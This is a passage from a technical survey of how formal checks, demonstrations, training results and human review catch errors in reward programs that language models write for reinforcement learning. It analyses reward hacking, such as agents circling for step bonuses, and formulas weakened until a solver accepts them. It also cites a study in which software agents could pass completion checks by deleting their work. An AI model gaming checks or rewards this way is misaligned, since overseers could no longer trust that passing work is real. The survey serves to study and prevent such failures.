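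Gurfinkel and Chechik quote IBM researchers who found that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. The IBM group wrote that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. However, *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that engineers in other studies did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. Those that are problems can be easy to miss because, as *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* points out, most tools return no evidence when a check succeeds.

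Specifications written by language models can contain even less. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had accepted, most of which were written by language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of that group contained only the original code, with no specification at all.

Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt another group's pipeline and ran it on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. This was partly because the worked example in the pipeline's prompt puts the expected results into test statements that the verifier assumes instead of proving. These figures are for code, and nobody has published a comparable rate for reward programs.

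The two non-triviality checks in the reward pipeline reject formulas that are always or nearly always true, but they don't catch a vacuous pass that the replacement test shows. Completion correctness requires that if the task is complete at the end, the subtask's formula was true at some point. Replacing the formula with "false" turns this property into "no run completes the task". In some layouts, no run completes the task within the steps that Z3 examines, so any formula passes this check there.

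### Twenty-five steps and fifteen minutes

A run in these checks has 25 states, so the agent takes 24 actions. Training episodes last up to 500 steps in Door Key and DroneSupplier, 190 in LockedRoom and 100 in the two robot tasks. Suppose that in Door Key the key is ten moves from the agent, the door ten moves from the key, and the goal ten moves beyond the door. The agent can't finish in 24 actions, so completion correctness holds for that layout whatever the formula is. The check is informative only for layouts the agent can finish in 24 actions.

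How much the 25-step limit matters depends on the fault. Proximity correctness compares each state only with the next one, so two consecutive states are enough to show a violation. If Z3 could start a run from any state that arises in an episode, 25 steps would be more than enough to check this property.

The model that Z3 checks probably excludes starts where the door is open and the key is far away, since the final formulas passed. From such a start, the agent could walk to the goal without touching the key, and an ordinary formula for "key acquired" would fail completion correctness.

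Z3 can still find a layout with everything close together, and a fault in how a formula handles neighbouring cells should show up there. The 25-step limit is more likely to hide faults that appear only after a long history, such as several setbacks in different rooms.

Potteiger and colleagues count a timeout as a pass, arguing that violations must then be hard to find. No check reached the fifteen-minute limit, but the rule could matter on a larger task, because an agent may often meet cases in training that are hard for a solver to construct. For the properties that require examples, a timeout would count against the formula, since the solver would have failed to find one.

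Misu and colleagues handle undecided cases more strictly in their tool for assessing Java specifications. The verifier tries to prove that the specification accepts a case and, separately, that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds within five minutes, the case doesn't count either way.

### The model and the real environment

Potteiger and colleagues' model of the grid matches the real rules, so they conclude that the verified properties hold in training for runs of the checked length. The same conclusion doesn't follow for the robot arm, because its model is only an abstraction.

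Gurfinkel and Chechik restate a theorem that helps show which results carry over from an abstract model to the real system. If the model can reproduce every behaviour of the real system, any property that holds for all the model's runs also holds for all the real system's runs. For a property that says certain runs exist to carry over, the real system must instead be able to reproduce the model's runs.

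The pipeline uses both kinds of property, so its model of the arm would have to match the real simulation in both directions. Potteiger and colleagues don't claim that it does, but they point out that the resulting rewards improved training.

For the grid tasks, the persistence check assumes that actions have predictable results, but half of the experiments used random versions of the tasks. When the agent can drop a key by chance, no policy can guarantee the kind of run that Z3 found.

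A learning agent may also be drawn to the places where its model is wrong. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) imagines a delivery robot that learned its model of a warehouse mainly from the central corridor. A rarely used shortcut offers a high reward, and the model predicts that it is safe, but forklifts cross it. Delgrange proposes measuring the model's error throughout training and treating poorly explored routes as uncertified.

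In the experiments by Potteiger and colleagues, the agents train in the actual grid or simulator, and only the solver uses the model. An error in the model therefore can't mislead the agent directly, but it can let a wrong formula pass the check.

The researchers built these models themselves. Having a language model write them would add another source of error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from plain language into PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. Newer language models may do better, but a solver can't detect such errors when the faulty translation is the model it works from.

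### A wrong formula that passes

A constructed example shows how these gaps combine. In Door Key, suppose GPT-5 defines "key acquired" to mean that the agent is within one horizontal or vertical move of the key, or that the key is absent from the grid. The first condition is wrong because it treats standing next to the key as having it. The second is sensible if a key the agent is carrying counts as missing and gets the value −1, which seems likely.

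The result depends on how GPT-5 defines "near the key" for the proximity formula:

| Check | "Near" means within one cell, or key absent | "Near" means within two cells, or key absent |
|---|---|---|
| Completion correctness | Pass: to finish, the agent must pick up the key, and it stands next to the key when it does. | Pass, for the same reason. |
| Completion non-triviality | Pass: in many runs the agent stays away from the key. | Pass, for the same reason. |
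| Proximity correctness | **Fail:** the agent steps from two cells away to one. The subtask becomes complete, but the agent was not near on the step before. | Pass: the agent already counted as near at two cells. |
| Proximity non-triviality | Pass: in many runs the agent stays two or more cells away. | Pass: in many runs the agent stays three or more cells away. |
| Persistence | Pass: the agent walks straight to the key, picks it up and holds it to the end. | Pass, with the same run. |

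With the narrower definition, the solver catches the mistake and returns a counterexample in which the agent takes one step towards the key. GPT-5 could then correct the completion formula by deleting the part about distance, or it could widen the proximity formula to two cells. Either change would pass the Z3 check. When the same property failed in PickAndPlace2, GPT-5 increased the distance thresholds.

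Another mistake would pass the checks regardless of the proximity formula. In LockedRoom, two doors matter, the one to the key's room and the locked one. Suppose that GPT-5 copies the formulas for opening the first door into the subtask for unlocking the second without changing the door. Z3 then runs the same checks on the same formulas, so they pass again. Opening the first door is necessary for finishing the task, it doesn't happen in every run, and the agent is near that door when it happens. Checking the five properties can confirm that a formula describes a necessary event, but not that the event is the one named in the subtask.

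### What the masks do with it

GPT-5's handling mask for the first door in LockedRoom doesn't allow moving forward, and Potteiger and colleagues write that the other masks follow a similar pattern. If so, the handling mask for the key would allow turning and picking up, but not moving forward.

The version of the key formula that passes defines "near" as within two cells. When the agent walks to two cells from the key, it counts as near, so it receives the reward for approaching and the tree switches to the handling mask. The agent can now turn and try to pick something up, but the key is out of reach and the agent can't step closer, so it stays there until the episode ends after 500 steps. The wide proximity formula would trap the agent even if the completion formula were correct, and that combination also passes all five checks.

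Now suppose the handling mask does allow moving forward. The agent steps next to the key, and the wrong formula marks the subtask as complete. The agent receives the reward, and the tree moves on to the door, whose approach mask doesn't allow picking anything up. If the agent walks away, it is penalized and the tree returns to the key. Picking up is allowed again, but the agent is now two cells from the key.

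In both cases the agent can use the pick-up action only when the key is out of reach, so it can never open the door. The one possible exception is an episode that starts with the agent facing the key, if the agent takes its first action before the tree sets a mask.

The mistake with the two doors has a similar effect. Once the agent has the key, the tree treats the locked door as open and switches to the masks for reaching the goal. Unless one of those masks allows toggling, the agent can carry the key to the door but can't unlock it.

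Without the masks, both mistakes do much less damage. An agent that stands next to the key gets the reward too early, but it loses that reward if it leaves without the key and keeps it if it takes the key. It also receives a separate reward for completing the whole task. Training might be slower, since no subtask reward depends on actually picking up the key, but the task remains possible.

Potteiger and colleagues also describe another way of making masks, which would avoid the trap at first. It records which actions an expert takes while each leaf of the tree is running. With the wrong key formula, the expert would pick up the key while the tree was already on the door subtask, so the door's approach mask would include picking up. But GPT-5 then refines these masks, and it might remove picking up because it seems out of place there.

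The checks therefore do not cover everything that affects training. A solver could have caught all these traps if the query had required at least one run that obeys the masks to reach the goal.

### Repair by weakening

When a formula fails a check, the language model can often make it pass by adding another case with "or". The new formula is true wherever the old one was, and in some other situations, so adding a case to the completion formula can never turn a pass on completion correctness into a failure. The same is true of the proximity formula and proximity correctness.

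Only the two non-triviality checks reliably guard against a formula that accepts too many runs, and they are easy to satisfy. They require N runs in which the formula stays false, no matter how many other runs it wrongly accepts. The persistence check doesn't consistently guard against this, because adding a case to a formula can also stop it from turning false again.

Sometimes the extra case is right. In the repaired doorway formula, "open or −1", the second part covers an agent standing in the doorway, which is possible only if the door is open. "Key acquired, or within one cell of the key" has the same form but is wrong. The solver can't distinguish these repairs without a rule about what must be true when the formula holds.

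Repeatedly weakening a specification until it passes can remove all of its postconditions. Houdini, an older tool for Java that uses no language model, starts with a large set of candidate statements made from templates and deletes those the verifier refutes until the rest pass. In the comparison by Misu and colleagues, the verifier accepted Houdini's specifications for 94.2% of the methods in one benchmark, compared with 68.3% for the best setup with a language model. But 16.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications across two benchmarks had no postcondition left. Misu and colleagues add that template-based tools like Houdini tend to produce specifications too simple to capture what a program does.

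Acceptance also doesn't show how a specification should change. In one of their examples, a method swaps the case of letters and leaves all other characters unchanged. The verifier accepted a language model's specification that excluded valid inputs such as "+" and allowed any capital as the result for a lower-case letter. Fixing it would require relaxing the condition on inputs and tightening the one on results.

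Faulty code can also mislead a language model into writing a wrong specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tests specifications written for faulty programs. In some cases the verifier accepted the faulty program under the new specification, mainly because the code had misled the model rather than because the specification was merely too weak. This risk is probably smaller in the reward pipeline because GPT-5 writes its formulas from the task and the environment's variables instead of from a finished program.

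Repairing a reward program against a fixed set of checks also makes those checks less informative. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, studied the automatic checks that decide whether a software agent has finished its work. They found 47 checks in their own published catalogue that passed when what they were meant to check was missing, so an agent could pass them by deleting its work. A reward formula that treats a missing key as an acquired one has the same weakness if the key can disappear without being acquired.

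After they repaired the checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged results got through. They then froze the checks and damaged results in new ways, and 23.3% of these got through. The authors conclude that the perfect score showed only that their original tests could expose no more flaws in the checks. Similarly, a formula that GPT-5 has revised until Z3 accepts it should be put through some test that played no part in the revision.

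### What a bounded proof still rules out

Despite these gaps, a solver can rule out errors that ordinary tests would probably miss. A test covers only the inputs that someone tried, as Vempaty and colleagues say about code. The grid has seven possible actions, so there are about 190 quintillion sequences of 24 actions from each starting position. Z3 checks all of them together, for every variant of the task.

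Potteiger and colleagues consider using expert demonstrations when no environment model is available, and they explain the main weakness of this approach. If the expert always drops the key after opening the door, the formula for having the key becomes false in every demonstration, so a good formula fails the persistence check. A solver avoids this failure because it also finds the runs in which the agent keeps the key.

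The two reported repairs give mixed evidence on whether the solver was needed. Any successful demonstration in LockedRoom passes through the doorway to the key's room, so one expert run would have exposed that error. The error in PickAndPlace2 appears only when the block reaches the target before the agent counts as near. Ten demonstrations by an expert that moves in small, careful steps might never include such a case.

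For the final grid formulas, the proof rules out one kind of error in all runs of up to 24 actions. An agent cannot finish any variant of the task while one of the completion formulas stays false throughout the run. A designer with ten demonstrations would know this for only those ten runs.

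## What a draft can be checked against

A check compares a draft with something else and can't catch a mistake that both share, so different comparisons catch different mistakes. Potteiger and colleagues compare GPT-5's formulas with five properties and an environment model that they wrote by hand. Other researchers compare drafts with rewards the environment already provides, existing rules, expert demonstrations, the results of training, or a person's idea of the task.

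### Rewards the environment already pays

Some environments already give the right reward, as Door Key does when the agent reaches the goal, but the agent doesn't know what earns it. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) use such rewards to correct a language model's account of the task. They assume that a hidden reward machine produces the rewards. Their method, LARL-RM, reconstructs this machine from the labels and rewards the agent observes as it acts.

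The language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, doesn't write the reward machine itself. It writes a simpler object, a finite automaton that reads a sequence of labels and either accepts or rejects it. If the automaton accepts a sequence, its last step may bring a positive reward. If the automaton rejects it, the last step should not. The automaton D is compatible with the true reward machine if, for every sequence of labels l₁l₂…lₖ with rewards r₁r₂…rₖ,

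rₖ > 0 ⇒ l₁l₂…lₖ ∈ L(D)

where L(D) is the set of sequences that D accepts. This definition works in one direction only. An automaton that accepts everything is vacuously compatible with any reward machine, though it also provides no help. A draft can be incompatible only by being too strict.

Training then repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays an episode and learns from it, using the current guess at the reward machine.
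2. If the guess predicts different rewards from the ones the agent received, the method stores the episode's labels and rewards.
3. If the automaton rejects a stored sequence that earned a positive reward, that sequence is a counterexample. The method adds it to the prompt and asks the language model for a new automaton, up to a fixed number of times.
4. Whenever the records or the automaton have changed, a SAT solver finds the smallest reward machine that reproduces every stored record and is compatible with the automaton. The agent then starts learning its action values from scratch.

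For the last step, the method describes an unknown reward machine with n states by four kinds of true/false variable:

- d(p, l, q): in state p, label l moves the machine to state q.
- o(p, l, r): in state p, label l pays reward r.
- x(λ, q): after the label sequence λ, the machine is in state q.
- y(p, p′): some label sequence takes the machine to p and the automaton to p′.

One group of constraints allows exactly one next state and one reward for each state and label. Another requires the machine to reproduce the records: if x(λ, p) is true and the next label in a record is l with reward r, then o(p, l, r) must be true. The remaining constraints run the machine and the automaton side by side. If y(p, p′) is true and l would take the automaton from p′ to a state that doesn't accept, then o(p, l, r) must be false for every positive r. The solver tries n = 1, then 2, and so on, and the first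 satisfiable formula gives the smallest machine that fits.

In Door Key, an agent that fetches the key, opens the door, drops the key and reaches the goal receives a reward of 1 at the last step, where the label is {open, goal}, and no reward before then. A one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 for {open, goal} reproduces this record, but it would also give that reward if {open, goal} were the very first label. If the language model's automaton accepts only sequences that end at the goal after the agent has held the key, it rejects that sequence, so the solver finds no solution with one state. With two states, the solver can use one for "no key yet" and the other for "has had the key", and give the reward only in the second.

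The draft gives the machine a memory that the rewards alone did not require. But the machine still gives no reward for picking up the key, because it has to reproduce the rewards that the agent observed. In LARL-RM, the draft therefore helps by leaving the solver fewer machines to choose from, rather than by shaping the reward as most generated reward programs do.

### Why a bad draft only costs time

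In their proof, Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues treat the language model as an adversary. Because the number of new prompts is limited, it can supply only finitely many automata. If one of them is incompatible, some sequence of labels exposes the mistake, and an agent that keeps exploring will eventually come across that sequence, so the method discards the automaton. Once the method has discarded all the incompatible automata and used up its prompts, it can still learn the machine from the rewards alone.

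They prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, provided that episodes last at least

m = max{2|M|(|A| + 1)n_max, |M|(|A| + 1)²}

steps, where |M| is the size of the environment, |A| is the size of the true reward machine and n_max is the size of the largest automaton the language model wrote. If the environment has 1,000 states, the true machine has three and the largest automaton has five, then m is 40,000. A Door Key episode in the experiments by Potteiger and colleagues lasts at most 500. The theorem also gives no limit on the number of episodes, so it shows that a bad draft can't permanently mislead the agent, but not that the agent will recover in a reasonable time.

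Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that has to reach certain intersections while obeying traffic rules. In the second of two case studies, the language model's automaton required the car to pass through one intersection on the way to another, but the true reward machine rewarded the car for reaching the destination by any route. The language model removed the extra requirement after the car earned a reward on a different route, which contradicted the automaton. The researchers report that their method sped up convergence by 30%, based on two small tasks with five runs each. When they kept an incompatible automaton without asking for a new one, learning could take longer than with no automaton.

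The guarantee requires an environment that already gives the true reward. Without one, observations can't reveal errors in the draft, so the method can't help with a new robot task for which nobody has written a reward. The method also treats the rewards it observes as correct. Suppose the environment used the earlier program, which gives 0.5 for picking up the key and subtracts 0.2 for dropping it. LARL-RM would learn a machine that rewards the loop of picking up and dropping the key, and the optimal policy would be to repeat it.

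### Existing rules

Sometimes nobody can provide the reward, but there are rules that any solution must obey. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks generated formulas against such rules with a system called AutoSafeLTL. The system turns the draft and each rule into Büchi automata, which read infinite sequences and accept those that take them through an accepting state infinitely often. It then tests whether the rule's automaton accepts every sequence that the draft's automaton accepts. If so, any behaviour that satisfies the draft also obeys the rule.

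A small language model, fine-tuned from Llama 3, drafts each formula. GPT-4 then matches the draft's proposition names to those in the rules, for instance by changing "go_straight_500m" to "straight_500m". If the draft fails the inclusion test, the test returns a path that the draft allows and the rule forbids. GPT-4 explains what is wrong with this path, and the small model revises the formula.

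On 300 driving tasks, 98% of the small model's first drafts failed the test, as did every first draft from GPT-4 and two other systems. After an average of 4.3 rounds of repair, none of the small model's formulas failed. The process took a little over a second per task, nearly all of it spent running language models.

The first figures probably reflect how strict the test is more than how dangerous the drafts were. For example, the draft "eventually *goal*" fails against the rule "not *open* until *key*" because it doesn't mention the door, so it accepts a sequence in which the door opens before the agent has the key. In the real grid, a locked door can't open without the key, but the inclusion test has no environment model, so a draft passes only if it implies the rule by itself.

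An easy way to make a draft pass an inclusion test is to join the rule to it with "and". If the two conflict, the combined formula accepts no sequences, so it passes vacuously. An inclusion test therefore needs at least a second test that the formula accepts some sequence, and neither test can show that the formula still describes the task.

In Li and colleagues' worked example, the instruction begins with going straight for 200 metres, and the first formula requires the car to do this eventually. The repaired formula replaces that requirement with F *p* ∨ G ¬*p*, which means that the car either drives straight for 200 metres at some point or never does. Every possible trip satisfies this clause, so it removes a restriction, although Li and colleagues describe it as adding one.

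As printed, the repaired formula doesn't imply the safety rule either. Part of the rule requires the car to have arrived whenever it has driven straight for a kilometre, and neither event appears in the formula. So the reported 0% may not mean what it would under the standard reading of the logic.

Li and colleagues say they put compliance with the rules ahead of fidelity to the instruction. On 1,000 tasks, the share of formulas that kept the main objectives fell from 94.7% after the first stage of fine-tuning to 91.1% after the third, which trains the model to repair violations. This tradeoff may be acceptable when the rules are strict prohibitions, but if a formula leaves out part of the task, any reward computed from it would leave out that part too.

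### Demonstrations

Demonstrations show the wanted behaviour directly, so nobody has to describe it in logic. In 2021, before language models wrote reward code, Zhou and Li used demonstrations to fill in the numbers in a hand-written reward program. Their algorithm looks for numbers under which an agent following the reward would behave like the expert. It trains a second network to distinguish runs sampled under the program from the expert's, and adjusts the numbers until the network makes mistakes.

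Simple tasks needed very few demonstrations. In Door Key, one worked as well as ten, and the reward learned on the small grid also worked on a larger one. In ObstructedMaze, where balls block locked doors and boxes hide the keys, six worked about as well as ten, but performance dropped sharply with fewer than six.

Zhou and Li also tested what happens without demonstrations. They filled in the numbers at random, subject only to their formal constraints. They trained agents on three such programs for each task:

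- In Door Key on a 16-by-16 grid, the random programs trained agents faster than the environment's default reward, but more slowly than the program fitted to demonstrations.
- In KeyCorridor, where the agent searches several rooms for a key, they trained agents more slowly than the default reward.
- In the largest version of ObstructedMaze, agents did well early in training and then tended to get worse.

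These experiments used no language model or SMT solver, but they are direct evidence that a reward program can satisfy its formal constraints and still be worse than no reward program. The constraints did help in the small Door Key grid, where the algorithm learned faster from demonstrations and constraints together than from demonstrations alone.

Language models can now write the whole program, and researchers can test it against demonstrations. In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to divide a task into subtasks and write code that detects when each one is complete. Their system, VLM-CaR, tests this code on a few expert and random runs before training. During training, the agent uses only the code, which takes much less compute than querying the model about every image. They report that the resulting rewards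 were very accurate and could train agents better than the original sparse rewards. Potteiger and colleagues based their Procedure baseline on this kind of reward.

Potteiger and colleagues suggest a similar test for their own formulas when no environment model is available. They would check the correctness and persistence properties on ten expert runs, and the non-triviality properties on ten runs by a randomly acting agent. The random runs could expose a mistake their solver misses. The faulty formula for "key acquired" described earlier was already true when the agent stood next to the key. Every expert run passes that spot, so checking expert runs can't reveal the mistake. A random agent may wander past the key without picking it up, and the formula would then be true when it should be false. But it may also pick up the key by luck, which would make a correct formula look trivial.

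Expert runs can also make a correct formula look wrong, as in the earlier example of an expert who always drops the key after opening the door. Potteiger and colleagues treat this as a false alarm and recommend using several experts with different strategies.

The alarm still points to a real problem. Dropping the key at that point is a sensible way to finish the task, but the reward tree would penalize it and send the agent back. The tree may therefore need to change, even though the formula correctly describes having the key.

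*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) derives reward code from expert runs. A language model proposes programs in an evolutionary search for code that explains the expert's behaviour. People can read the resulting program, unlike a reward stored in a neural network. But many different rewards can fit the same runs, so the program needs to be tested on runs not used in the search.

### Results of training

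Training can also reveal that a specification is correct but too vague to learn from. AutoSpec, the system presented in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025), starts from a specification written by a person and changes it when the agent fails to learn. It uses no language model, but the same procedure could be applied to a specification that a language model drafted.

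The specifications use a small language called SpectRL. A task such as Door Key becomes "achieve *key*; achieve *open*; achieve *goal*", where the semicolon means "and then". The language also has "or" for alternatives and "ensuring" for conditions that must hold throughout. AutoSpec turns the specification into a graph. Each node is a region of states, and each edge is the task of getting from one region to the next without leaving a safe area.

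A learning algorithm trains a separate policy for each edge. If a policy succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec examines its runs and tries four changes in order:

1. It shrinks the target region to the part that the agent has reached, and removes places where the agent failed from the safe area.
2. It adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs.
3. It restricts the starting region to states from which the agent succeeded.
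4. It adds a detour through another region in the graph.

AutoSpec keeps the first change to the specification that lifts the policy above the threshold. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the new specification also satisfies the original. In one test, the goal region included a room the agent couldn't escape. Excluding that room raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. On a long route through several rooms, adding a waypoint raised the success rate from 20% to 90%.

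On randomly generated grids of 100 rooms, the full AutoSpec system raised success from about 20% to about 60%. The average time rose from around 240 to 390 seconds because AutoSpec had to train policies for the new edges. But the method needs some successful runs to learn from. With a different learning algorithm, which spread its exploration across the whole graph, the agent never completed some of the edges, so AutoSpec couldn't repair them.

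AutoSpec can only make a specification stricter, so it can't fix one that rejects good behaviour. GPT-5 can repair a formula by adding another case with "or", which makes the formula accept more. AutoSpec might be able to fix a specification that accepts too much, if the mistake causes a failure later. For example, if "key acquired" is true when the agent is only next to the key, the agent may reach the door stage without the key and fail to open the door. AutoSpec could then restrict the start of that stage to states in which the agent has the key.

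AutoSpec misses mistakes in the final goal. If the specification counts standing near the goal as reaching it, an agent that stops nearby meets the specification, so AutoSpec finds nothing to repair. A separate measure of success, such as Eureka's fitness function, could reveal the mistake.

### Human inspection

A person can check a reward program against a purpose that nobody has written down. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) makes this easier by having GPT-4o write a reward machine with a plain-English description of each state. GPT-4o also writes the labelling functions in Python. A second model criticizes the draft, and the first revises it over several rounds. In any round, a person can take over as critic and type a correction.

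For Door Key, a person confirmed that the machine was correct after three rounds and changed nothing. Nor did anyone need to correct the machine for a Minecraft-like game in which the agent has to mine a diamond. Other tasks did need help:

- In UnlockPickup, the reward machine ignored the possibility that the agent might drop the key. A person asked for a transition that takes the progress back.
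- In KeyCorridor, the machine paid too rarely. A person suggested rewarding the agent for going through doors or entering new rooms.
- In the robot-arm tasks, agents learned to grasp an object but not to move it to its destination. A person changed the sizes of the rewards and left the events alone.

A careful reader could find the missing transition in UnlockPickup before any training. In the robot-arm problem, the reward machine listed the right events, and only the agents' behaviour showed that the numbers were wrong, so the human check also depended on training results.

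Creus Castanyer and colleagues also give two conditions that a reader can check in a reward machine. First, no cycle may have a positive total reward. In UnlockPickup, for example, picking up the key gives a reward of 0.1 and losing it gives −0.1, so an agent gains nothing by repeating the two. Second, the final reward must be larger than the total an agent can collect without finishing. They sketch a proof that a policy that is optimal under a machine that meets both conditions is also optimal for the original task.

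The conditions rule out the key-dropping loop, but they don't rule out detours when later rewards count for less. Suppose that reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and takes at least twenty actions. The machine also gives 0.1, once, for entering a room that isn't needed, and visiting that room adds six actions. With γ at 0.99, the direct route has a return of about 0.83 and the detour about 0.88, so the agent learns to take the detour. It still finishes the task, but takes longer than necessary. A reviewer would also have to check whether each intermediate reward is for something necessary.

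Having people read every machine is impractical when there are many tasks. For a set of 1,000, Creus Castanyer and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3-30B, judge whether the machines and their code were correct. But this judge may misinterpret a task in the same way as the model that wrote the reward. The researchers say that human reviewers are not strictly required but can improve the results, and they suggest formal verification as a way to rely less on reviewers.

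### Comparing the sources

| Source of truth | What a pass establishes | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rewards | Given long enough episodes and unlimited exploration, the agent's policy is optimal for the environment's reward. | The agent explores at length and starts learning again after each correction. | An error in the environment's own reward. |
| Existing rules | Every run that the draft accepts obeys the rules. | Someone has to write the rules in logic. | A missing part of the task, or a formula that no run satisfies. |
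| Demonstrations | The draft fits the runs in the test. | An expert has to perform the task, sometimes only once. | Good strategies that the expert never uses, and errors that no run exposes. |
| Results of training | The agent can learn the task as specified. With AutoSpec, any run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the original. | Each change requires more training. | A wrong final goal, and the cause of failure when the agent never succeeds. |
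| Human inspection | A reviewer found no mistake. | A person has to review each task. | Anything the reviewer overlooks, including problems that appear only in training. |

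## Mistakes language models make in reward code

How much these comparisons can help depends on which mistakes language models make. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write reward programs for nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks. They trained agents on the programs and looked for recurring errors.

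Each program is a Python function that runs after every action. It receives the agent's observation, the action, the environment's own reward and a few labelled facts, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. It can also store information during an episode, such as whether it has already given a one-time bonus. Code that crashes on dummy inputs goes back to the model for up to three retries, so the errors that matter here are in programs that run.

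### What goes wrong

One of the most damaging errors was reward flooding, in which a program gives a small reward at every step until the total outweighs the reward for finishing. One program for the eight-by-eight Door Key grid gave 0.02 for every forward action. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high total reward but reaching the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

Other programs used the interface incorrectly. MiniGrid numbers its actions, so that 0 means "turn left" and 2 means "move forward". Some programs treated a number as the wrong action, and some looked up information that the environment isn't guaranteed to provide.

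More rarely, the bonuses were too small compared with the final reward to give the agent useful guidance. This error is hard to distinguish from other reasons an agent might fail to learn. Wang and colleagues present their audit as qualitative, descriptive evidence, so it identifies these errors but does not measure how often each occurs.

The interface errors depended on the prompt. When the prompt listed all seven actions, the meaning of every number in the observation and every available fact, no accepted program used an undocumented fact or an invalid action number. But that check would probably miss a valid number used for the wrong action. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) describes a satellite routing system that handles missing facts with two language models. One proposes a reward and the other writes the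 code. If the proposal needs a variable that doesn't exist, the second model returns the variable's name and a request for a new proposal before training starts.

Robot tasks offer more ways to misread the interface. A review, *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists programs that get the direction of an axis wrong, mistake a local observation for the whole state, or confuse finishing a task with running out of time. The most dangerous programs it describes run without an error message but reward the wrong physical quantity. The review also finds language models better at judging the direction of a desired change than the size of its reward. They can usually work out that a distance should shrink, but not how much to reward shrinking it.

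### Why a small payment changes the best policy

Suppose a Door Key program pays 1 for reaching the goal and 0.05 for every step the agent spends beside the key. If the agent stays there forever, its discounted return is

0.05 + 0.05γ + 0.05γ² + … = 0.05 / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, standing next to the key forever gives a total discounted reward of 5, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. The best policy is therefore to walk to the key and stay there. Episodes end, but 23 steps beside the key are enough to give more than 1.

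A bonus much smaller than 0.05 can also make waiting the better choice. A goal twenty actions away is worth about 0.83, so any bonus above 0.0083 per step will do this if the episode is long enough and the bonus stops when the agent leaves. Agents that give more weight to the future are more vulnerable. At γ = 0.999, the 0.05 bonus is worth up to 50.

The circling agent fits this calculation. At 0.02 per forward action, an agent that never had to turn could collect up to 2.

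Flooding can also do harm when the two policies are close in value. In one Door Key run that Wang and colleagues publish with its code, the first draft gave the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 per step for holding the key. Holding the key forever is worth at most 1, about the same as the goal. But the agent receives the holding bonus as soon as it has the key, and it can't learn what the goal is worth until it reaches the goal by chance. After 500 practice episodes, the agent succeeded 29% of the time.

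### Payments that leave the best policy alone

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this problem by construction. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, the program adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Over a whole run, the discounted sum of these additions is

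[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. *TACO* (2026), which applies the idea to training agents that use tools, points out that this amount doesn't depend on the policy. Every policy that starts from the same state loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

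Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy even when the potential is wrong. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) tests this in a world with three states, using potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the real reward. These potentials moved the value of the starting state from 0.9 to −5.05, but walking straight to the goal was still optimal. A misleading potential can still make an agent slower to find the optimal policy.

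The condition about the final state is easy to break in code. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that every terminal state needs a potential of zero when episodes have a finite length. Suppose Φ is 5 beside the key and the episode stops after 100 steps. If the program doesn't then set the potential to zero, an agent waiting beside the key keeps 5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 1.8, so waiting is again worth more than the goal.

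Designers more often pay for events, such as picking up the key. The table gives the discounted value of five ways to reward the key, for an agent that starts right in front of it and never goes on to the door, with γ at 0.99:

| How the program rewards the key | Pick it up and keep it | Pick it up and drop it, forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for every step holding it | 5.00 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 for every pick-up | 0.50 | 25.13 |
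| 0.5 for the first pick-up only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 for every pick-up, −0.5 for every drop | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A potential of 0.5 while holding it | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Giving the reward only once, as the earlier reward machine does, stops the loop, but it can still make a detour worthwhile. It also leaves the agent no reason to pick the key up again after dropping it by accident.

An equal penalty for dropping the key restores that reason and makes the loop worth less than holding the key. But like the reward tree, it also penalizes the agent for putting the key down once the door is open.

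With a potential, the agent receives 0.495 when it picks up the key, loses 0.005 for each step it carries it, and loses 0.5 when it drops it. An agent that still holds the key at the goal also loses 0.5 there, because the final state has a potential of zero. Dropping the key early therefore causes no net loss, and the agent still gets an immediate signal that picking it up was progress.

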